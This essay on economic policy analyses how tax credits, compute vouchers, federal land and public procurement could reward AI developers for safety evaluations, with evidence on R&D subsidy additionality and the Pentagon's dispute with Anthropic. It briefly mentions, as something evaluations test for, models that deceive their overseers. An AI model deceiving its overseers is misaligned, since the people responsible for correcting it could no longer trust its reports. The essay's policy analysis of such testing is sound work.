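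A government could also use a difference in refund rates to pay for safety. Suppose it refunded 50 percent of every recipient's costs and 80 percent for those that published an independent safety evaluation. A company with a bill of C$1.5 million would gain C$450,000 by qualifying for the higher rate, so it would accept any evaluation with a net cost below that amount. The government would not have to exclude anyone, and companies whose products posed little danger could skip the evaluation and take the lower rate.

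Other subsidies could weaken this incentive. The 2025 guide allows recipients to combine aid from different levels of government, up to 100 percent of eligible costs. If a province paid half of a company's bill, the federal government could add only the other half, and the company would gain nothing from qualifying for 80 percent. To keep the incentive, the law would need a lower ceiling on combined aid for companies without an evaluation.

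Under the 2025 guide, a multinational with a registered Canadian company counted as a Canadian provider if the computing and data stayed in Canada. The new 80 percent rate requires Canadian ownership. Like the old definition, a requirement to have "an evaluation" would be easy to meet unless the rules specified who carried it out and what they tested.

The 2025 guide also lets the ministry require repayment. Projects with strong benefits to Canada may get money they never have to repay, while those with weaker benefits may have to repay all of it. For projects in between, the ministry can waive repayment if the company reaches agreed milestones, such as registering significant intellectual property in Canada. A safety scheme could make an independent evaluation of the model one of these milestones. The company would then have the money while it trained the model, but would have to repay it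 if it released the model without the evaluation.

### Moving computing power around

Suppose a lab already uses 100 units of computing power for safety research, and a government gives it 20 more that it may use only for safety. The lab can run a fifth of its safety research on the government's chips and move 20 of its own units to capability work. Safety research still gets 100 units, so all of the extra computing power goes to capability work. An inspector who checked the government's 20 units would find only safety research.

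Economists call resources fungible when one unit can replace another in this way. A food voucher works much like cash for a household that already spends more than the voucher's value on food, and a restricted compute voucher has the same weakness. The lab divides the extra 20 units according to its own priorities. If it would put a tenth of any additional computing power into safety, the voucher adds two units to safety and 18 to capability.

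The lab can divert only the computing power it already uses for safety. If it used five units, it could divert all five, and the 20-unit voucher would still raise its safety total from five to 20. A university group with no computing power of its own would gain all 20. In general, a restricted grant of *g* units to a lab that would otherwise have used *s* guarantees an increase of *g* − *s*, or nothing if *s* is larger. The safety teams that already use the most computing power are therefore the worst recipients of restricted vouchers, unless the grant exceeds what they already use.

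Computing power is less fungible in practice than in this example. A frontier developer may refuse to put its most valuable model on a machine that outsiders operate, and research written for one kind of chip may not run easily on another. UKRI also reserves the right to pause projects when the country has urgent needs. These obstacles keep some of the developer's safety research on its own chips. They also make the public chips less useful for studying the most capable models, which are likely to pose much of the danger.

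The government could require the lab to keep its own safety computing at 100 units. This would stop the lab from cutting its contribution, but it would bring back the baseline problem from the tax credit. If the lab had planned to grow to 130 units, it could stay at 100, add the 20 public units and comply while doing less safety research than it had planned.

Giving the computing time to an independent evaluator is a simpler solution. An evaluator that tests other companies' models but doesn't train its own has no capability work to divert the time to. It still needs access to the models, which the voucher doesn't provide.

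A conditional voucher doesn't depend on separating safety work from capability work. The government accepts that the recipient may use all 20 units of compute to train a stronger model, and in return sets a requirement that covers the whole company or every model it releases. The public openly pays for capability work, and the value of the bargain depends on how demanding the requirement is.

### Whom vouchers can influence

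Voucher budgets are tiny compared with the spending of the largest technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $410 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. At 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, Canada's entire fund equals about eight hours of that planned spending. The $80 million a year that companies contributed to the NAIRR pilot equals about one hour. Some of the $740 billion is not for AI, but voucher budgets would still be tiny compared with half of it.

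The British awards look just as small when measured in GPU hours. A start-up can get at most a million GPU hours from Sovereign AI, which a developer with 100,000 GPUs uses in ten hours. No frontier developer would delay a release for an award of that size, and most of the programmes for companies exclude large firms.

Demand for the computing time is strong among small companies. Over 200 applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in the first three months of the British start-up offer, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even with every chip running continuously. Demand for Canada's fund also far exceeded its original C$300 million, and the 89 companies supported so far have received an average of C$1.3 million.

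This excess demand is the best argument for adding safety conditions to vouchers. A government that already turns applicants away can favor applicants that test their models without spending more on computing time. Some applicants would drop out, but others would take their places. The program would still lose value if the condition excluded the best projects, so it should apply mainly to companies whose models could do serious harm. Sovereign AI's applicants include founders building frontier models. A start-up that sets up good testing early may keep it when it no longer needs public help.

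Such companies can outgrow vouchers quickly. In October 2026 the Canadian government backed a C$7 billion funding round for the AI developer Cohere, as Stan notes. The round was seven times the size of the compute fund. At that stage, a government would have more influence over a company as an investor than as a supplier of computing time.

### Federal land with security terms

Frontier developers need sites, electricity and permits on a scale that few governments besides the largest can offer. In January 2025, during his last week in office, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure that directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to identify at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The companies would pay to build and run the data centres. They would also have to follow federal security guidelines, including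 for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models developed there.

This was close to a conditional subsidy, with the government offering access to land instead of cash. Even at a market rent, access can be valuable to a developer if it saves time. In the earlier example, each week of delay cost a developer $10 million, and it needed $55 million to take part in the evaluation programme. Starting work six months sooner on a federal site would be worth $260 million to the same developer, almost five times as much.

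The order had two weaknesses as a safety policy. Its evaluation terms covered only models developed on the federal sites, so a company with data centres elsewhere could have avoided them by training its most dangerous models there. The government would also have rewarded developers for accepting evaluations by helping them build faster, so the overall effect on safety would have depended on how much the evaluations achieved.

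President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and issued another to speed up permits for data centres. The new order still offered federal land and financial support, but without comparable terms for evaluating models. Nobody could have built a large data centre in the six months between the two orders, so there is no evidence of how the original terms would have worked. The quick reversal also gives developers reason to doubt similar offers, because a company that plans to run a data centre for 20 years will not give much weight to a benefit that the next president can cancel.

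### A credit for data centres

A tax credit written into law would be harder to cancel. Many American states already exempt data centres from some taxes, but OpenAI's 2025 request to extend the federal semiconductor credit to data centres would help them much more. That credit, the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, then refunded 25 percent of a company's investment in making semiconductors and the tools to produce them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*, OpenAI wanted it to cover the domestic production of AI servers too. The company also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of critical components. Extending the credit would probably need an act of Congress.

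A 25 percent credit on a $10 billion data centre is worth $2.5 billion, so almost any developer would agree to safety evaluations if Congress made them a condition of the credit. The main objection is that the credit would overpay developers. The one in the earlier example would receive about 45 times the $55 million it needed. If a tenth of the $740 billion planned for 2026 qualified, the credit would cost $18.5 billion, enough to pay for more than 300 such evaluation programmes. Most of the money would go to construction that the companies had already planned.

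The case for a conditional credit is better if Congress intends to subsidise data centres anyway, because adding a safety condition would then cost the treasury little. The relevant comparison would be with the same credit without the condition. A developer that objected to the condition could build without the credit, but it would have to compete with rivals whose data centres cost a quarter less.

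Congress would also have to decide who must meet the condition. The owner of a data centre is often a cloud company that rents it to a developer. If the law required only the owner to qualify, the developer could release an untested model without affecting the credit. If the credit depended on the developer's behaviour instead, the owner would need a contract that let it recover any lost credit from the developer. An investment credit also usually arrives when the building opens, but the developer may train new models there for years afterwards, so the government would need the power to claw the credit back for as long as it expected the evaluations to continue.

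### Rewarding developers for moving computing power

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes paying developers to change how they use the computing power they already have. Its 2026 report responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. IFP is mainly concerned with automated AI research, in which AI systems are used to improve AI. It suggests the government set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of this research. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work.

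IFP does not argue that automation yet justifies such a scheme. As a first step, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that evaluates AI models, write guidelines on the right balance between capability research and research on monitoring, control and alignment. It also recommends that CAISI contract with frontier developers, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams.

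That subsidy would be a restricted voucher for the organisations best able to shift computing power between uses. It would also be small. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, most of which would presumably pay for staff and testing. Even the full $84 million is only about what the four companies plan to invest every hour in 2026.

A government could deal with fungibility better by rewarding a developer for the share of its total computing power that goes to safety. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units and uses 100 for safety. If it receives 20 units restricted to safety work and moves 20 of its own from safety to capability work, its safety share falls from 10 percent to 9.8 percent. An inspector who looked only at the 20 new units would approve, but a government that paid for increases in the share would pay nothing.

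Under IFP's version, however, a developer could qualify by moving computing power from risky research not only to safety research but also to serving customers or building new applications. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, because they would earn revenue from the computing power they moved. The proposal might also slow the most dangerous research without increasing safety research. Because the reward begins only when a developer crosses a threshold, it might give developers a reason to cross it. Galle warned of a similar problem, that companies may behave badly until the government pays them to stop.

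The government would also have to know how a developer uses all its chips. IFP describes several ways to find out, such as inferring the type of work from a data centre's power use or re-running a small sample of its computations. None is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

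## Public procurement that favours safer AI

Governments also buy AI and can favour suppliers whose models meet a safety condition. Unlike an agency that hands out tax credits or computing time, a buyer can test the finished product before paying. American governments have made little use of this advantage. California is planning certifications that would rely on suppliers' own statements, and federal contract terms give agencies a right to test models but set no minimum standard. The Defense Department has instead used its purchasing power against a developer that refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its model.

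### Three kinds of preference

Suppose a state agency wants an AI system for its call centres. A developer with a certificate from an independent safety evaluation bids $10.5 million, and a developer without one bids $10 million. If the agency buys on price alone, the uncertified developer wins.

An eligibility rule excludes uncertified developers, while a price preference lets them bid but discounts certified bids when the agency compares prices. If a certified developer bids $10.5 million and an uncertified one bids $10 million, an agency with a 10 percent preference compares $9.45 million with $10 million. It chooses the certified developer and pays it the full $10.5 million. Some governments instead add 10 percent to the uncertified bid, which raises it to $11 million here, so the certified developer still wins.

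A scoring advantage gives the certified developer extra points. Suppose the agency awards up to 70 points for price, 20 for quality and 10 for the certificate. The uncertified developer's bid is cheaper and gets all 70 price points. The certified developer's bid is 5% higher and gets 70 × 10/10.5, or 66.7. If their quality scores are equal, the certified developer wins by 6.7 points. If the uncertified system scores seven more points for quality, its developer wins instead.

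| Rule | Comparison | Winner | Highest price at which the certified bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | $10.5 million against $10 million | Uncertified | Just under $10 million |
| Eligibility rule | Certified bid only | Certified | Whatever the agency will accept |
| 10% price preference | $9.45 million against $10 million | Certified | Just over $11.1 million |
| 10 points out of 100, equal quality | 76.7 points against 70 | Certified | Just under $11.7 million |

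An eligibility rule can be expensive if only one supplier qualifies, because that supplier has no competitor to keep its price down. A price preference limits the premium, while points make it harder to see. In this tender, 10 points out of 100 would let the certified developer charge almost 17 percent more than its rival, even though they sound like a 10 percent preference.

The preference costs the public $500,000 in this example, but it may be worth much more to the certified developer, which wins a contract it would otherwise have lost. If the contract brings a profit of $2 million, that profit is the developer's reward for having the certificate. Part of the reward comes from the profit its rival loses, which cannot happen with a tax credit. A certificate gives less of an advantage as more bidders obtain one, but by then the agency can choose among several evaluated models.

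A single contract will rarely justify a demanding evaluation. The developer in the earlier example needed $55 million to take part in an evaluation programme. At $2 million a contract, it would have to win 28 contracts that it would otherwise have lost. A preference for thorough evaluations will therefore work only if many public buyers accept the same certificate.

### California's supplier certifications

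On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which told California's Department of General Services and Department of Technology to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers. The order tries to use the state's purchasing power to "shape market behavior", according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. It applies to companies anywhere in the country that want to sell to state agencies.

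Suppliers would "attest and explain" their policies and safeguards in three areas, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*:

- illegal material that people might spread or exploit with the technology
- biased models, including those without any means of preventing bias
- breaches of people's civil rights and freedom of speech

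California's order calls for attestation, a company's statement about itself, rather than evaluation. The duty to explain makes this somewhat stronger than ticking a box, and a company that lies to a public buyer takes a legal risk. But a developer can truthfully describe a safeguard that does not work. The three areas also omit most of the dangers that frontier safety evaluations test for, such as help with biological weapons or models that deceive their overseers.

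The departments' 120 days to make recommendations ended on 28 July 2026, according to Baker Botts' *California publishes executive order on AI*. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) describes the order as legally modest. That seems closer to the truth than Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, which credits the order with giving AI guardrails "teeth". The certifications "may" become part of state contracting, and the order does not direct agencies to review their existing contracts. It also does not specify whether a certification would be an eligibility rule or only one factor in choosing a supplier.

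The departments do not appear to have published their recommendations or adopted any certification since July. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), a later order on AI safety signed on 18 September, mentions the procurement order in its preamble but reports no results. The new order focuses on independent verifiers and requires the state to publish application criteria for them by May 2027. California could then require a verifier's report instead of an attestation when it buys AI. The governor's office has since turned to rules for all large developers, as shown by the promise of "mandatory safety standards" in the title of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

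### Federal contract terms and tests

Three memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, set the general policy. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers the use of AI and requires agencies to test a system and assess its likely impact before relying on it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. M-25-22, issued at the same time, covers buying and directs agencies to favour American AI, avoid dependence on a single supplier and stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without permission. M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order that requires any language model agencies buy to follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

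These memos deal mainly with how well a system will serve the agency that buys it. They protect people affected by the agency's decisions, but they give developers no general advantage for testing whether their models could help someone attack a power grid.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, has turned parts of this policy into a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001. It published a draft in March 2026, a revision in June and a final version at the end of September, which took effect on 19 October. The clause was issued as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data (Wiley, *GSA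 Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

Under the final terms, the government may run its own automated tests of the model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The supplier has seven days to report any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. But the terms summarised by Will and Wiley set no minimum level of safety, so the supplier would not have to report guardrails that were weak from the start.

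The tests could also work against safety, because the government may check for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that nobody knows exactly what this phrase means. An official might treat a refusal to help with a harmful request as ideology. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version much less open to political abuse than earlier ones, but still sees some room for an agency to coerce a supplier.

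In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, the federal evaluation agency, to develop tests for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies try out and use AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes tests of performance, security and functionality in ordinary government work, along with guidelines for testing models before agencies use them. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST launch AI evaluation standards partnership* reports that CAISI will also choose benchmarks and test models hands-on.

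Central testing spares each agency from repeating the same work. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GSA offers to handle acquisition and testing for agencies that use the platform, which now charges them a fee. To turn this service into a safety incentive, GSA could publish a required score or display better models more prominently on the platform. The announced work is closer to a buyer's quality control, and a model that summarises benefit claims accurately and securely can still be dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker.

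### When the buyer objects to a safeguard

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required some developers to remove safeguards. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A developer would therefore have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policies, but could presumably have left in place any refusals the model had learned in training, because the draft did not require retraining. The draft also required suppliers to warn the government when they weakened their guardrails.

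A reasonable argument for such a term is that elected officials and courts answer for what a government does, and a tax agency or an army should not discover partway through its work that a supplier disapproves of a lawful task. The argument against it is that the law often lags behind the technology, so a lawful use can still be dangerous, and that a developer may know more than its customer about where a model fails.

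Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban on refusals from the June revision after strong objections from industry. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, also welcomed a narrower licence (PSC, 2026). The June draft was stricter only in its terms on unbiased AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, and GSA removed most of that language from the final version. The final clause still overrides a supplier's own terms of service where they conflict.

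A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic began over the same issue. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion:

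- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February it refused.
- On 3 March he declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

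The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

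The government's argument is about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the department denied it the required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court was likely to take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

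The department's case is a stronger reason not to buy Claude than it is for the designation. An army that wants a product without restrictions can look for another supplier, but the designation also limits what other contractors may use in their defence work. People also disagree about whether Anthropic's two restrictions make AI safer. Those who trust existing law to govern military AI may see the restrictions as a private company overruling an elected government.

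Developers have learned that they can lose federal business by keeping a restriction. Other public buyers have responded differently. Newsom's March order directs California's chief information security officer to review federal supply chain risk designations and issue guidance for state purchasing, according to Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the federal government initially ordered all its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Yet in October GSA agreed a new deal for civilian agencies to buy Claude at a discount. No single safety policy would satisfy all of these buyers.

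### Whether private buyers follow

Public purchases could influence far more AI use than the government pays for if they change what private customers expect. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from green building. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied California cities that required new public buildings, but not private ones, to meet LEED, a standard that awards points for features such as energy efficiency.

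Simcoe and Toffel compared the cities with similar ones that had no such policy. Private developers adopted LEED faster in cities with the policy, and more local building professionals gained expertise in it. A simple comparison could be misleading, because residents who care about the environment may want both green town halls and green offices. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities and used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on changes in policy unrelated to local demand.

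They attribute this to a coordination problem in green building. Property developers hesitate to order a LEED building when few local architects know the standard, and architects have little reason to learn it until somebody orders one. A city's guaranteed demand gives architects a reason to learn it. Public demand could likewise give AI evaluators the customers they need before they can train staff and build testing tools. Once they have done so, evaluations should become cheaper for everyone.

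In *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016) found that when federal purchases in an American state shifted towards high-technology products, companies there spent more on research. This suggests that public demand can influence innovation as well as the adoption of an existing standard, but it does not show that buyers can direct the research towards safety.

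Unlike a builder, an AI developer can sell the same model to a ministry and a million private customers, so an improvement made for the ministry can reach the others immediately. But the developer can also make a separate version for government, as Anthropic does with Claude for Government, and limit some safeguards to that version. A procurement preference would have wider effects if the certificate covered the underlying model and every product built on it.

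Private demand is a more serious limit. A LEED-certified office can save its owner money on energy and help attract tenants. Companies that buy AI want protection against data leaks and wrong answers, so a certificate for security or reliability could well spread. They have less reason to pay for evidence that a model won't help somebody else build a weapon, and the case for public money is strongest for this kind of evidence.

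### Government sales and developers' revenue

The dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how much influence a large public buyer has. In February 2026, the month it refused the Defense Department's demand, Anthropic put its annual revenue at about $14 billion, based on its sales at the time. If the department had spent the entire $200 million in one year, the contract would have made up 1.4 percent of that revenue. At a 20 percent profit margin, it would have earned Anthropic $40 million, less than the $55 million cost of the earlier evaluation programme.

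A developer that can give up a contract of this size to keep a restriction could also give it up to avoid a safety condition. But Anthropic had more at stake than the contract, because defence contractors buy AI too, and a rule about what they may use can affect many more sales than the department's own purchases. A safety condition that covered contractors would have similar reach.

Civilian agencies offer developers even less direct profit. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies could use Claude for $1 per user until the end of October 2026, and that Google was offering Gemini for 47 cents per agency. A 10 percent price preference on a $1 bid is worth only ten cents, and developers evidently valued government users for other reasons, such as the prospect of later sales. An eligibility rule could threaten those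 sales in a way a price preference could not.

Anthropic's new agreement charges agencies for what they use, at 40 percent below its usual prices. Revenue from such contracts should grow as agencies use AI more, which would give the government more leverage over developers. But a government that has just negotiated a large discount might have to accept a smaller one if it also asks developers for a costly evaluation.

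Public buyers are therefore more likely to get safety measures that cost developers little. At a 20 percent margin, government sales of $10 million would cover a condition that costs a developer $2 million a year, but a $55 million programme would need sales of $275 million. Giving CAISI access for testing, publishing existing evaluation results and reporting weakened guardrails could all be cheap enough for government sales to cover. Those sales would not cover a long delay to a frontier model's release unless public buyers became a much larger part of the market.

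## Whether the payment buys safety that would not have happened anyway

A developer that collects a tax credit for its safety work might have done the same work without the credit. Additionality is the extent to which a subsidised activity would not have happened without the subsidy. Governments have faced this problem for decades with research and clean energy subsidies. Additionality has often been lowest among recipients that were large, well funded or already planning to do the subsidised work, and many frontier developers fit that description.

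### Extra spending, extra activity and extra safety

Suppose a developer would spend $100 million on safety research without help. The government offers a 25 percent credit on all such research, and the developer raises its spending to $115 million. The credit costs $28.75 million and produces $15 million of extra spending, or about 52 cents per public dollar. Of the $28.75 million, $25 million pays for research the developer would have done anyway. The developer's own contribution falls from $100 million to $86.25 million.

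If spending is *S*₁ with the subsidy and *S*₀ without it, and the subsidy costs *G*, the extra spending per public dollar is (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / *G*. Rao and Simcoe call this the additionality ratio in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*. A government can find *S*₁ and *G* in its records, but nobody observes *S*₀, so all the research described below tries to estimate it.

Extra spending may not produce extra activity, because the money can go into higher pay for the same researchers. Extra activity may not produce extra safety either, since a developer could run 20 more evaluations and release the same model with the same safeguards. The OECD's *The Impact of R&D Tax Incentives* similarly distinguishes input additionality (extra research spending) from output additionality (extra innovation and better performance).

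Rao and Simcoe point out that a subsidy with a ratio below one can still be worthwhile, because the extra research may be worth far more to other people than it costs. In the example, most of the credit is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. At the extra cost of 30 cents per dollar of tax used earlier, raising the money costs the economy $8.6 million. Each dollar of extra research returns between 75 cents and a dollar to the developer, who gets back about $13.1 million of the $15 million spent. The credit therefore benefits society if the extra research is worth at least $10.5 million to outsiders, or 70 cents per dollar of research. A voter who gives no weight to the shareholders' gain would want it to be worth about $2.50 per dollar of research.

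### What research credits have bought

The best evidence that research credits can work comes from smaller British companies. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) studied a reform that, from August 2008, doubled the asset limit for the generous small and medium-sized company rate from €43 million to €86 million. Companies just below and just above the new limit were much alike, so a gap that appears between them only after the reform is probably due to the tax relief. Companies could have shrunk on paper to qualify, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues sorted them by their 2007 assets.

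After the reform, companies just below the limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than those just above it. Average spending before the reform was £74,000. They also filed about 0.05 more patents a year, against an earlier average of 0.066, and the extra patents were no worse in quality. These figures understate the effect of the generous rate, because some companies below the asset limit did not qualify for other reasons. Most of the response came from companies that already did research.

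Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that between 2006 and 2011 the whole British scheme cost £962 million a year and produced £2.25 billion of extra research a year, about £2.30 for each pound spent. They attribute more than half of that research to large companies, whose response they did not measure. For those companies, they assumed the weakest response consistent with their data on smaller ones, and they warn against generalising from small companies to large ones.

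The warning matters because much of the effect seems to come from a shortage of cash. A small company may be unable to finance a promising project because a bank can't take its scientists as collateral, as it could a building. Tax relief supplies some of the money. The British effect appeared only in industries where companies held little cash relative to their capital.

Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, found further signs of this in 19 OECD countries between 2000 and 2021. Smaller companies responded more than large ones in their spending on research staff and materials, but not on machinery and buildings, which can serve as security for a loan. Younger companies also responded more.

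Appelt and colleagues found that research spending responded much less to tax incentives at large companies. They compared groups of companies by country, industry and size as tax rules changed, and measured the elasticity of research spending, which is the percentage by which spending rises when the after-tax price of research falls by 1 percent. This was 1.3 for companies with 10 to 49 employees, 1.0 for those with 50 to 249, and 0.3 for larger ones, though the last figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The elasticity was essentially zero for large companies that did a lot of research relative to their size.

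If *k* is the elasticity and *s* is the rate of a credit on all spending, the additionality ratio is [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] / *s*. The table applies this formula to a 25 percent credit for companies that would each have spent $100 on research without the credit.

| Type of company | Elasticity | Spending with the credit | Cost of the credit | Extra research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 | $145 | $36 | $1.25 |
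| Medium-sized | 1.0 | $133 | $33 | $1.00 |
| Large | 0.3 | $109 | $27 | 33 cents |
| Large and research-intensive | About 0 | About $100 | $25 | About 0 |

A column on the economics site VoxEU gives similar figures for actual tax relief: over €1.40 of research per euro for small companies, €1 for medium-sized ones and about 40 cents for large ones. Appelt and colleagues estimate an average of 60 to 66 cents per dollar across all companies, which is lowered by large companies because they receive about half of the relief. The developer in the opening example raised its spending by 15 percent, which is close to the average response in their data when companies are weighted by research spending.

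Older American studies are more encouraging. Rao and Simcoe list a study of about 1,000 manufacturers that found $2 of extra research per dollar of credit, and a study of 116 multinationals that found between $1.30 and $2. The data in both are more than thirty years old. They also list a Dutch study in which large companies did 80 cents of extra research per dollar and small ones $3.20. Assuming no extra research from a large company may therefore be too pessimistic, but assuming a dollar or more per dollar of credit looks optimistic.

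In the wider literature, researchers agree that subsidies increase research spending but are less sure what the spending achieves. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of work on grants and tax credits. Most studies found that public money added to private research, but the effects on patents were less certain, and those on productivity less certain still. In Finland, for example, Fornaro and co-authors found that grants led companies to hire more research staff but did not significantly raise output per worker. Fornaro also describes an analysis that pooled 52 studies and allowed for journals' tendency to favour striking results. It found that subsidies did not reduce private research, but increased it only weakly.

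### What this implies for frontier developers

A frontier developer is a large, research-intensive company that can raise billions from investors, so a 25 percent credit is unlikely to finance a safety project that the company could not otherwise afford. Based on the OECD evidence, a credit for all its research would lead to almost no extra research.

A credit for safety research alone might do better, because the developer would only have to change the mix of its research, not the total. A developer that spends $10 billion on research, including $100 million on safety, could double its safety budget by moving 1 percent of the total. The credit would then cost $50 million and produce $100 million of extra safety research. None of these studies measured how readily companies move researchers between subjects in response to a credit. Companies could also easily reclassify researchers on paper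 without changing their work, which makes false claims more tempting.

The cash-poor organisations in AI safety are mostly independent evaluators, young companies and university groups. Subsidies should change more of their decisions than those of richer organisations, if the money arrives when they need it, through a grant or a refundable credit. Most of them do not train frontier models, so the public would benefit mainly when developers used their methods and findings. The British study gives some reason for hope that research would spread in this way. In fields with fewer than about 200 patenting companies, research prompted by the tax relief also increased patenting by technologically similar companies, by between a fifth and two fifths as much as it increased the recipient's own. AI safety is also a small field, though much of its useful work is never patented.

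### Higher pay for the same researchers

A government can increase research funding much faster than universities can train researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found from American survey data that federal research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

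A small pay rise can have this effect because it also goes to the researchers the developer already employs. If the developer in the opening example spends its whole safety budget on pay, a 4.5 percent rise means that $115 million buys only as much work as $110 million did before. The extra activity falls from $15 million to $10 million, which is 35 cents per public dollar.

Goolsbee adds that higher wages raise costs for companies that receive no subsidy, which then do less research. In AI safety, the losers could be the organisations that check developers' work. Suppose a developer uses its credit to hire ten researchers away from an independent evaluator. The developer's accounts show ten additional safety staff, but the total number in the field is unchanged and the evaluator has ten fewer people.

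Others have found less of a problem. The VoxEU column reports no evidence that tax incentives affect wages. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues argue that inventors can move to Britain from abroad, and that the rise in patents shows companies did more research as well as spending more on it. Both results concern research in general, for which companies can hire many kinds of engineers and scientists. Far fewer people can study deception in language models, although machine-learning engineers could retrain. A subsidy that grows over several years would give them time to do so, and would probably lose less to higher wages than a large sum spent at once.

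### Rebates, electric cars and wind farms

Researchers who study clean energy subsidies often ask how many recipients would have acted without the money, a group economists call inframarginal. *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs* (Boomhower and Davis, 2014) examines the Mexican appliance programme mentioned earlier. It compares households on either side of several eligibility thresholds, who could get different amounts of money, to measure how much the amount mattered. Larger subsidies attracted more households, but in a 2013 draft Boomhower and Davis predicted that 75 percent of participants would have replaced their appliances with no rebate. Raising the rebate to attract a few more households therefore also meant paying more to the large majority who would have replaced theirs anyway.

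Federal tax credits for electric cars had a similar result. In *What Does an Electric Vehicle Replace?*, Xing, Leard and Li used a survey of car buyers' second choices to model how people choose cars. They then simulated the 2012 to 2014 market without the credits, as one of them explained in a Resources article of the same name. They found that the credits raised electric car sales by 29 percent, but that 70 percent of the credits went to households that would have bought an electric car anyway.

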